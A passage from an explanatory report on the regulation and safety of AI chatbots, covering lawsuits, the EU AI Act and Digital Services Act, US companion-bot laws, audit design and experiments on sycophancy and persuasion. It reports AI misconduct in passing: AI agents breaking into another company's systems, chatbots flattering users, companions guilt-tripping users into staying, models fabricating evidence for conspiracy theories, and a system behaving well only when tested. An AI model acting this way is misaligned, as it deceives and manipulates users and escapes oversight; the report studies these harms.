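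These suits partly avoid having to prove causation, which would defeat the claims of the people with insomnia in the earlier example. A family has to connect ChatGPT to one death, while a state that accuses a company of deceiving the public can focus on what the company claimed and knew. The state may still need to prove particular harms to recover damages for them.

Outsiders often find it hard to establish what a company knew, and here the states rely partly on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own admissions. Their complaints cite, for example, OpenAI's disclosures about a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into another AI company's systems. A company's lawyers could conclude from this that frank reviews are legally risky. It would be a loss if companies stopped publishing them, because OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update is one of the most informative public accounts of how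 a chatbot came to flatter its users.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, can demand information from companies before it accuses anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported. Neither the orders nor the subpoenas are findings that a company broke the law.

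### What a case can prove

One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot can write something its maker says it should not. A case can also reveal a mechanism, such as OpenAI's extra reward signal, and what people knew at the time. Sometimes it exposes a missing duty, as when nobody had to follow the Zurich committee's advice, or when xAI published its conclusions without the supporting evidence.

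Cases cannot establish how common a harm is. Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that number by 1%, there would be 1,080 more or fewer deaths. The dozens of suits against OpenAI are compatible with either effect.

The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative. Relatives have to find the conversations, suspect a connection and get a lawyer to take the case. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue, and a user who slowly became more isolated may not realise there is anything to sue about. A rise in lawsuits could therefore reflect more harm, more users or more lawyers who know how to bring such cases.

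### Fast answers and slow ones

| Case | Who explained, and to whom | Evidence | Consequence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The airline, to a tribunal | Screenshots, emails | 812.02 Canadian dollars | 15 months after the chat |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, to the public | Whatever the company published | Withdrawal, promised tests | 4 days to start the withdrawal, 8 to the full review |
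| Grok | xAI, to the public | Unpublished internal investigation | Change reversed, prompts published | About a day |
| Reddit experiment | Researchers and university, to moderators, Reddit and the press | Comments, draft results, statements | Warning, bans, no publication | Days from public disclosure to the decision not to publish |
| Character.AI (Garcia) | Companies, to a federal court | Allegations that no trial tested | Settlement | 15 months after the suit |
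| OpenAI (deaths and self-harm) | OpenAI, to California courts | Conversations, plus any records the court orders it to produce | Undecided | 15 months since the Raine suit, as of November 2026 |
| OpenAI (states) | OpenAI, to ten state courts | Public claims, admissions, whistleblowers | Undecided | Eight states sued almost 14 months after a joint warning |
| Federal Trade Commission | Chatbot companies, to the commission | Answers and documents it demands | No finding from the demands themselves | First orders in September 2025 |

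On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general sent a joint warning letter to a dozen AI companies, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). A second letter followed that December. Lawsuits may take years to resolve. States sued Meta over harm to children in 2023, and the company settled with nearly every state in August 2026 for $18 billion.

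Public complaints brought the fastest fixes, but only for faults that many people could see and that a company could reverse in a day. Neither OpenAI nor xAI had to produce its internal records in response. Courts can demand those records, but the families who need them have waited more than a year. Chatbots change much faster than that, so a jury may judge the replies of a model that OpenAI stopped offering long before the trial.

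## Laws, company commitments and outside checks

Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, while legislators have tried to act earlier by banning some kinds of influence, making chatbots identify themselves as AI and requiring the largest companies to look for harm. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act covers AI systems in general, and its Digital Services Act covers large platforms and search engines.

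### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans manipulation only when four conditions hold together, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
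3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition covers both the company that supplies a chatbot and the business that uses it. The ban still applies if the program is released free as open-source software. It does not cover research and testing before release, so a laboratory may build a manipulative chatbot to study it.

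The Commission does not read "purposefully" in the second condition as requiring human intent. A system can learn manipulative habits from its training data, or because human raters rewarded them, and the ban can apply even if nobody at the company wanted this. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify. However, the Commission does not count manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider took suitable precautions. It is similarly lenient about facts that a system invents.

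For the third condition, authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. They can consider a particular person instead when a system tailors its influence to individuals. The distortion need not have happened yet, as long as the evidence shows that it is likely.

The fourth condition keeps the most systems outside the ban. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it builds up. In the Commission's examples, a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, may fall under the ban, but one that imitates human feeling to keep people engaged does not if serious harm or unhealthy dependence is unlikely. A chatbot is also allowed to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary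 and the benefit is lasting.

These rules apply differently to the three example conversations from the discussion of manipulation. The user who lost their savings on a café has suffered significant harm, so the dispute would be over whether the flattery was incidental. That is getting harder for a developer to claim, since every developer now knows about sycophancy. Losing an hour's sleep to one guilt-inducing goodbye is too little harm to qualify, although a year of such goodbyes might be enough. The voter who heard thirty one-sided facts is the least protected, because the facts were true and a changed vote is hard to classify as physical, psychological or financial harm, the kinds on which the Commission concentrates.

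A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The Commission does not count loneliness as such a situation, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult therefore has to rely on the first ban.

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes from the size of these fines that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

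### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 is lighter and has no harm threshold. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* that the notice must come at the first interaction. A line in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is "I am a digital assistant", which could describe a person. The chatbot must also answer truthfully when a user asks what it is. Companies can skip the notice where it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, as with a coding assistant or a character in a single-player game, but not for a robotic pet that closely resembles an animal.

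Generated text, images and sound must also carry a mark that computers can read. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban also took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

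Disclosing that an AI was writing would have stopped the invented trauma counsellor on Reddit. Disclosure does much less about a chatbot that says it is a machine but not whose interests it serves. In one of the flattery experiments, knowing that an AI had written a reply did not weaken the reply's influence.

### Enforcement so far

The amendments also changed who enforces the Act. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive authority when one company or group develops both the model and the chatbot, or when the AI is part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while a national authority generally oversees a small companion app that uses another company's model. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

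The EU AI Office has few staff to enforce the AI Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the Office's powers over general-purpose models began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified lab incidents as the subject of the first real test of the rules. Regulators have begun to use the Act, but these first steps were not cases about manipulated users.

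Anyone can complain to a national authority about a practice banned by the AI Act, but the Act does not provide compensation for victims. A separate directive on defective products is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It covers software, and people can claim for damage including medically recognised psychological harm.

### Large services and researchers' access to data

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must look for harm across their whole audience by assessing the systemic risks that their design and algorithms create. They must also reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The risks include harm to minors, mental well-being and elections. The big social media platforms have had these duties for years.

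On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated three more services, including ChatGPT, which must comply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine, which leaves it unclear how much of the chatbot the duties cover. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. OpenAI will also have to assess its advertising system and publish a record of the advertisements it shows. None of these duties apply to a companion app with two million European users, however attached those users are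 to it.

The Act gives researchers two ways to get data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including some at non-profits, can collect publicly accessible data. The second route works well for social network posts but badly for chatbots, because their conversations are private. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using the first route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

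The evidence of enforcement is firmer here. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, in a case it had opened two years earlier.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, and on suicide in particular. New York and California both passed laws in 2025.

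| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Who is covered | Operators of systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship, which remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and discuss personal matters | Operators of chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations |
| What users must learn | That they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | That the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors also get a reminder and a suggested break every three hours |
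| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol to detect warning signs and refer users to help | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to help |
| Reports | None | Yearly from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |

California's definition looks broad enough to cover a general chatbot that people confide in, but the law exempts customer service bots, many video game characters and smart speakers. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes of this kind, according to JCOTS, the Virginia commission. The California law gives users a right to sue, which matters because attorneys general have many other consumer problems to handle. A user still has to show that the violation caused an injury, which is difficult to prove.

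Neither law bans manipulation in general. A companion that has told an adult it is an AI may still act hurt when that adult says goodbye. Some of the 16 state laws passed by the end of July 2026 go further for minors, limiting unpredictable rewards and manipulative design. JCOTS doubts that states can enforce such rules well, because they lack a technical agency to clarify vague phrases like "reasonable efforts". Companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, or users' right to read it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but no federal chatbot bill had become law by August.

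### What companies have promised

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but the duties it helps them meet are legally binding. The AI Office expects companies that do not sign to comply in some other way. The code's safety section, which applies to the most capable models, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. Signatories must test for it, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents.

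OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety part, and Meta refused. The definition fits a propaganda campaign much better than an AI companion that keeps one person awake, even if it does so to a million people separately.

Google DeepMind's safety framework also sets thresholds, called "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tests for this with experiments like the nine described earlier, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). Under the September 2025 version of the framework, if a model reaches a critical capability level, the company must show in a review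 before external launch that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

King calls the manipulation level exploratory. It gives no figure for how much influence is too much, and Google DeepMind itself judges whether a model has reached it. The level concerns what a malicious person could do with the model, so a chatbot that flatters everybody a little because raters liked flattery could stay far below it.

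Even so, this is more than some competitors have promised. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a serious risk, but the company dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models in its October 2024 policy but set no threshold, because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. Both companies later signed the European code, which commits them to assess a risk for which those policies set no limit. There is good reason to prefer the code, because a company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes.

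### What outside checks would find

A rule against hidden influence is of little use if nobody can find the influence. Suppose a chatbot company makes a deal with a lender and secretly instructs its chatbot to recommend that lender to users who ask about loans and seem worried about money. These worried users are 5% of those who ask about loans, and the chatbot recommends the lender to 60% of them, compared with 20% of the other users who ask.

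To detect the instruction, an auditor needs to ask the chatbot two sets of questions that differ in one detail, such as overdue rent. With only 50 questions in each set, the lender should appear about 10 times in one and 30 times in the other, which is very unlikely to be luck. If the auditor only asks "Where should I borrow €5,000?" a thousand times, the lender will appear about 200 times and nothing will look wrong. Running many prompts is easy, but guessing what triggers the instruction is hard. A system could also behave well only when it detects a test, which the Commission gives as an example of a deceptive technique.

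Incident reports would probably miss the scheme. A borrower who pays €150 too much doesn't know it, and no company has to report a slightly expensive loan as a serious incident. Reports are much better at revealing rare, severe harm. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, an auditor who runs 10,000 test conversations has only a 1% chance of seeing it, but a family or a doctor may report a case when it occurs. Under the European code, a signatory that learns its model was involved in a death has ten days to tell the AI Office. California's yearly reports will be harder to interpret because they count referrals to crisis services, which can rise when more users are in distress or when the chatbot gets better at detecting distress.

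Researchers with access to real conversations would not have to invent the right question. Among 100,000 conversations about loans, about 5,000 would come from worried users, and 3,000 of those would contain the recommendation instead of the expected 1,000. The researchers would still need to compare worried users with the rest, because the rate across all 100,000 conversations would be 22% instead of 20%, a difference that is easy to overlook. They, or a program, would also have to read what people wrote about their debts.

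Despite the audit and the records, the company could still argue that this lender accepts people with poor credit, so an honest adviser would also recommend it more often to someone behind on the rent. Somebody would have to see the instruction itself to settle the matter. An inspector from the AI Office could demand it, or an employee could reveal it through the whistleblower channel. If the company had produced the same slant through training, there would be no instruction, and the inspector would need to know which replies the training had rewarded.

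The checks work best in sequence. An audit or records give an authority grounds for suspicion, and the authority can then demand documents that no outsider could get. JCOTS criticised the lack of independent testing and incident reporting in the United States, which leaves authorities there without a dependable source of that initial evidence.

### The dispute over the harm threshold

Even if an inspector found the instruction, Article 5 might not apply, because each borrower lost €150. The Commission considers scale when it assesses harm, and a million such losses total €150 million. But it adds that "individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On that reading, many small losses do not amount to a significant harm.

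Akbulut and colleagues want testers to count process harm as well as harmful outcomes. They point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. A rule that applies only after significant harm occurs also gives testers little to examine before a release.

Defenders of the threshold can argue that much ordinary influence would be at risk without it. Advertisers, charities and doctors all try to change what people do, and some of them appeal to fear. An automated check for manipulation can also flag fair warnings, as may have happened in the DeepMind experiments, and a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover would have reason to remove those warnings. The danger is greater in politics, because a government that could punish a company merely because its chatbot shifted opinions could use that power against its critics.

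European consumer law also covers part of the gap. It prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to change an average customer's decision, and it does not require significant harm. It would probably cover the loan scheme and might cover the guilt-inducing goodbye, because the Commission's 2021 guidance on that law treats continuing to use a service as a consumer's decision. But it does not cover votes. If the secret instruction favoured a political party instead of a lender, the main protection would be the duty to assess risks to elections, which applies only to very large services.

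Requiring proof of serious harm is easier to defend for a ban than for a duty to investigate, because a mistaken ban does more damage. It blocks legitimate persuasion, whereas a mistaken investigation wastes some of the company's money and effort. The Digital Services Act already makes this distinction by requiring companies to study risks to well-being or elections before anyone has proved serious harm to a particular user. But it assigns this duty by audience size, which is a weakness. A search engine with 45 million occasional users must investigate, while a companion service with two million nightly users need not, even though the companion's users may be at more risk.

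## Tests of safer designs

A duty to reduce a risk helps only if someone knows how to reduce it. Researchers have tested some safeguards on thousands of people, but others have only been proposed. The best-tested ones change a chatbot's instructions or tell users more about its purpose.

### Instructions to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards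 made little difference.

In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when promoting a theory, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it complied, it was about 64% as persuasive as before. This comparison is between experiments with separately recruited participants, which is weaker than random assignment, but differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

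A chatbot given the instruction can still mislead people with true statements. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under the instruction, chatbots that argued for a theory raised belief in it by about 5 points. The campaign chatbot that gave a voter thirty accurate facts against a rent cap would also comply with the instruction.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, a second chatbot told participants that the first chatbot had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and covered the exact claims each person had heard. A propagandist's targets would rarely get such a correction, although a company that discovered a fault in its chatbot could use its stored conversations to send similar ones.

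Whoever writes a model's instructions can also remove the instruction to be accurate. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build in a restriction that a business customer's instructions do not easily override. The developer and anyone else able to retrain the model can still remove that restriction. The GPT-4o in the first experiment lost its safeguards through retraining.

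### Warnings and labels

Users may also be able to protect themselves if they know what to expect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short warning that language models can have motives besides accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, people who saw the warning changed their political views 48% less than those who did not (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling them which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

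The 48% may understate how much the warning protected people. The chatbot mostly argued against people's initial views, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, even without any argument. Suppose people moved 8 points without the warning and 4 with it, and 2 points of each shift were drift. The warning would then have cut the effect of the arguments from 6 points to 2, a reduction of two-thirds rather than half. The measured reduction was small in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

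Labels that only identify the author as an AI have done much less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The effect did not differ significantly among people who thought an AI had written the messages, people who thought a human expert had, and people who saw no label.

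Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label identifying the chatbot as an AI in live conversations with 1,500 adults in the UK. The label resembled the notice that European law now requires. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. In every group, at least 98% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue and the order to hide its goal, and their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points. A label might still matter on social media, where people often don't know that an account is automated.

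Warnings can weaken honest persuasion too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was instructed to truthfully correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. People who read the warning were also less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

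In that warning, Republicans read that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had donated to Democrats, while Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both facts were true, but selecting a different one for each party made the same chatbot look biased in opposite directions. A politician who disliked a chatbot's corrections could use the same technique.

| What people learned before the conversation or message | Study | Effect on persuasion |
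|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detectable |
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detectable |
| AI systems may be biased, in no stated direction | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detectable |
| Someone may have told the AI to persuade them | Orchinik and Rand | Down 48% |
| The chatbot's actual instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by about half |
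| The chatbot is biased against their party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 23% to 28% |

People seem to resist when they learn about a speaker's motive, rather than when they learn that the speaker is a machine or might be wrong. But none of these experiments tested whether a warning reduces a dishonest chatbot's influence much more than an honest one's, as a good warning would. There is better evidence for the accuracy instruction, which weakened arguments for conspiracy theories and left arguments against them about as effective as before.

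Disclosure also relies on the honesty of the organisation that wrote the instructions. The company that secretly steers worried borrowers to one lender would not voluntarily publish its arrangement. Even an honest campaign has a reason to withhold its instructions, because people who read them found its methods less acceptable and supported harsher penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosure to be mandatory and open to audit.

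### Reminders and breaks

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a message during long sessions asking whether it was a good time for a break. Its announcement, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), gave no figures on whether such messages work.

The closest test was on social media, where the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority (2025) interrupted 269 teenagers' sessions with small prompts for six weeks. Their daily activity fell by 31% to 36%, and they did not feel that the experience had got worse. However, the prompts appeared in every session, and some AI companions send messages pleading with users to stay, which a social media feed does not.

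*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) paid some participants, chosen at random, $40 a week to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. They became less lonely than those who continued, which is rare causal evidence that ordinary use can contribute to loneliness. But all the participants had agreed beforehand to give up AI for that price, which probably excluded the most attached users. Two weeks without AI is also far more drastic than a pop-up that people can dismiss with one click.

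New York and California require some chatbots to remind users that they are not human. In an opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they warn that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. In the experiment with political chatbots, the label did not make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot, which offers some support for the claim that reminders don't work. The experiment did not test whether reminders distress lonely people.

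### Training away flattery

Developers can also try to remove sycophancy during training. A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, so an agreeable reply can score well even if it is inaccurate. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement and getting facts right. They wanted the model to change its answer when the evidence changes but not when the user insists. For example, a new clinical trial could change its answer about a drug's safety, but a user who claims to be a doctor and says the drug is safe should not. The method reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on a test that used kinds of pressure not included in training.

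Anthropic focused on conversations about relationships, in which it had found a sycophancy rate of 25%. It identified the situations that most often led Claude to flatter people and used those situations to create artificial training examples. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects. Other differences between the two models may have contributed to the improvement.

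Researchers disagree about which stage of training needs fixing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to human ratings that favour agreement, even with a false premise. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's rating data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of people's preferences.

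However, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which compares models before and after each stage of training, finds that flattery generally increases most when a model learns to imitate sample replies. Later training on preferences added little or nothing. If commercial models follow the same pattern, developers will need less flattering sample replies as well as cleaner ratings. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that ratings can still make flattery worse.

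### When users prefer the worse adviser

Direct measurements of how much these methods reduce user satisfaction are hard to find. A company could measure this by randomly giving users the old or the retrained model and comparing their ratings and return visits. The best available clue is the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred the flattering chatbot's replies and were more inclined to use it again. In the first two conspiracy experiments, people also rated the chatbot that promoted a theory as more informative than the one that debunked it, but the debunking chatbot rated higher when the ratings from all four experiments were pooled.

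A company that makes its chatbot more honest may therefore lose customers. Suppose 90% of users return the following week if the chatbot flatters them and 87% if it does not. For a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, the difference is 36 million people. If one in twelve of them pays, that includes three million subscribers. The benefits of honesty, such as a user's decision not to sign a café lease, do not appear in the company's accounts.

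OpenAI says that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that the people it helps will subscribe. Return visits are a better measure than minutes because a good answer can end a conversation quickly. But people may want to return to a flattering adviser as well as a useful one, and counting return visits would not reveal the difference.

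The conflict has limits, since a programmer will soon abandon a chatbot that praises broken code, and OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable update within days even though early users had liked it. Competition works less well for personal advice, because someone who falls out with a friend after a flattering conversation never learns what honest advice would have achieved. A rule that applied to every company would help, because an honest company's rivals would also lose any business that flattery brings in.

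Sometimes what satisfies users is also in their interests, and only the company's revenue suffers. The Danish teenagers used social media about a third less without feeling worse off, but the platforms had less of their attention to sell. Companions, by contrast, can keep users giving attention they may not want to give. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that often expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Users could feel drawn into comforting a companion even when its demands seemed unnatural.

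### Proposals with little testing

Kirk and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should aim for "socioaffective alignment". An assistant that people use for years influences what they want, so satisfying each request is not enough. The relationship as a whole should support people's autonomy, competence and ties to others. For example, a chatbot that writes every difficult message to a user's sister may do what the user asks and still leave them less able to talk to her. Developers would still need to decide how to measure socioaffective alignment and how much dependence is too much.

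*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers and companion chatbots, suggests more specific measures. A separate program could check replies before the user sees them and flag farewells that use guilt or claim that the system will suffer. The developer would train and test the companion to be warm while also being truthful, disagreeing with users and letting them leave in a healthy way. The farewell check looks easy to test, because the audit of companion apps has already measured how often they use such tactics.

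Other proposals would have assistants respond to bad behaviour by users. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, argue that unconditional support could teach people to expect the same from friends, or help them harm others. They suggest three responses:

- Distancing: the assistant becomes more neutral and less talkative, for instance when a user is abusive.
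- Disengaging: it refuses a request, such as one for help with cheating in an exam.
- Discouraging: it tries to make the user reflect on a harmful plan.

The response should be proportionate, usually starting with the mildest option. Lange and colleagues leave open how to balance autonomy against paternalism and say that developers need evidence on when to use each response. Their approach also imposes a consequence on the user without requiring anyone at the company to explain why the assistant turned cold. A user whom the assistant misjudged would need some way to appeal.

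Distancing is riskiest when a user shows signs of unhealthy attachment. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an AI companion's personality changes, so an assistant that withdrew from its loneliest users might hurt the people it was supposed to protect.

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes managing social effects roughly as a thermostat manages temperature. The system has six layers. The developer turns values into measurable limits, maps who could be harmed, builds the limits into the model, gives users tools that support their own judgment, and monitors the results. A governing body makes the most important decisions. During training, each adjustment to the model's settings, θ, would follow a rule like this:

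θ ← θ − η (∇L(θ) + λ Σ ∇cᵢ(θ))

Here L measures how badly the model does its ordinary task, and each c measures a social harm, such as the gap in error rates between two groups. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, so subtracting it pushes that quantity down. The size of each step is η, and λ sets how heavily the social harms count. If λ is zero, the developer ignores them. As λ rises, the developer gives up more performance on the task, much as the penalty on preference shifts reduced a simulated feed's engagement.

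Basir applies the idea to a city's news recommender. Personalisation could narrow what residents see, and community groups that attract few clicks could lose visibility. The city might therefore limit how unevenly the recommender distributes attention and review whether the recommender should be designed to maximise clicks at all.

Measurement is the weak point. Changes in loneliness or public debate may take months to appear, and by then the company may have replaced the model. A rise in users' loneliness could also mean only that more lonely people have signed up, in which case tightening the limits would not address the cause.

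### Disputed goals

Better measurement will not settle what these systems should aim for. For example, a man might join a companion app because he wants help making friends, then say a year later that he would rather talk to the companion. It is unclear whether the companion should keep encouraging him to go out.

The case for accepting his new preference is that it is his life, and he knows much more about his circumstances than the company does. People often outgrow old wishes, and an assistant that held them to what they wanted a year ago would be patronising. However, the app may realistically have created the preference that now justifies its use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same kind of design as the MIT and OpenAI study. According to its title, emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not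 chosen it.

One compromise is to let users set limits in advance, such as no conversations after midnight, and make them wait a day before removing one. This respects what they decided when calmer, but it works less well when someone's judgment is impaired. Carers and professionals interviewed for *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), which concerns people with cognitive impairments, particularly valued features that limited conversations or directed users towards other people. The users did not always welcome the interruptions, and one valued AI because it felt like having someone with them.

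People disagree about how warm assistants should be for similar reasons. *Tool or Companion?* points out that many people are lonely and cannot get or afford psychological care. A chatbot is always available, and De Freitas reports that some users credit a companion app with preventing their suicide. Making assistants colder could take away the only support such people have. But *Tool or Companion?* also argues that simulated empathy and constant validation may gradually change how users see themselves and others, though parts of that argument are still untested. An AI companion may also provide less relief than another person would, and its warmth may make it harder for users to seek other people out.

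Both sides may be confusing warmth with expressing needs. An assistant can be kind about a user's bad day without claiming to be lonely itself, and most complaints about clinging companions concern claims of that kind. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a warm companion that expresses needs or an equally warm one that does not. If the companion that expressed no needs relieved as much loneliness and left users freer to leave, developers would have little reason to build companions that express them.

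The widest disagreement is over who should choose the goals when a system affects a whole population. Public authorities have a strong claim because a feed or chatbot can change an election or a town's traffic for people who never agreed to use it. Customers also cannot vote on its design. The strongest objection is that a government could use this power to influence its own citizens' opinions. Governments already take an interest in what models write about politics. For example, Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

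Basir would identify the values through participatory or institutional processes, but people would still disagree about who should take part. Even when a system is instructed to be accurate, someone has to judge what is accurate. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, the researchers let ChatGPT determine what economists agree on.

Governments could prohibit only methods such as fabricated evidence and secret instructions, and let users choose among chatbots that state their goals openly. That would give officials less power over opinion, but it would not stop an honest chatbot from giving the same three arguments to millions of people who freely chose it.
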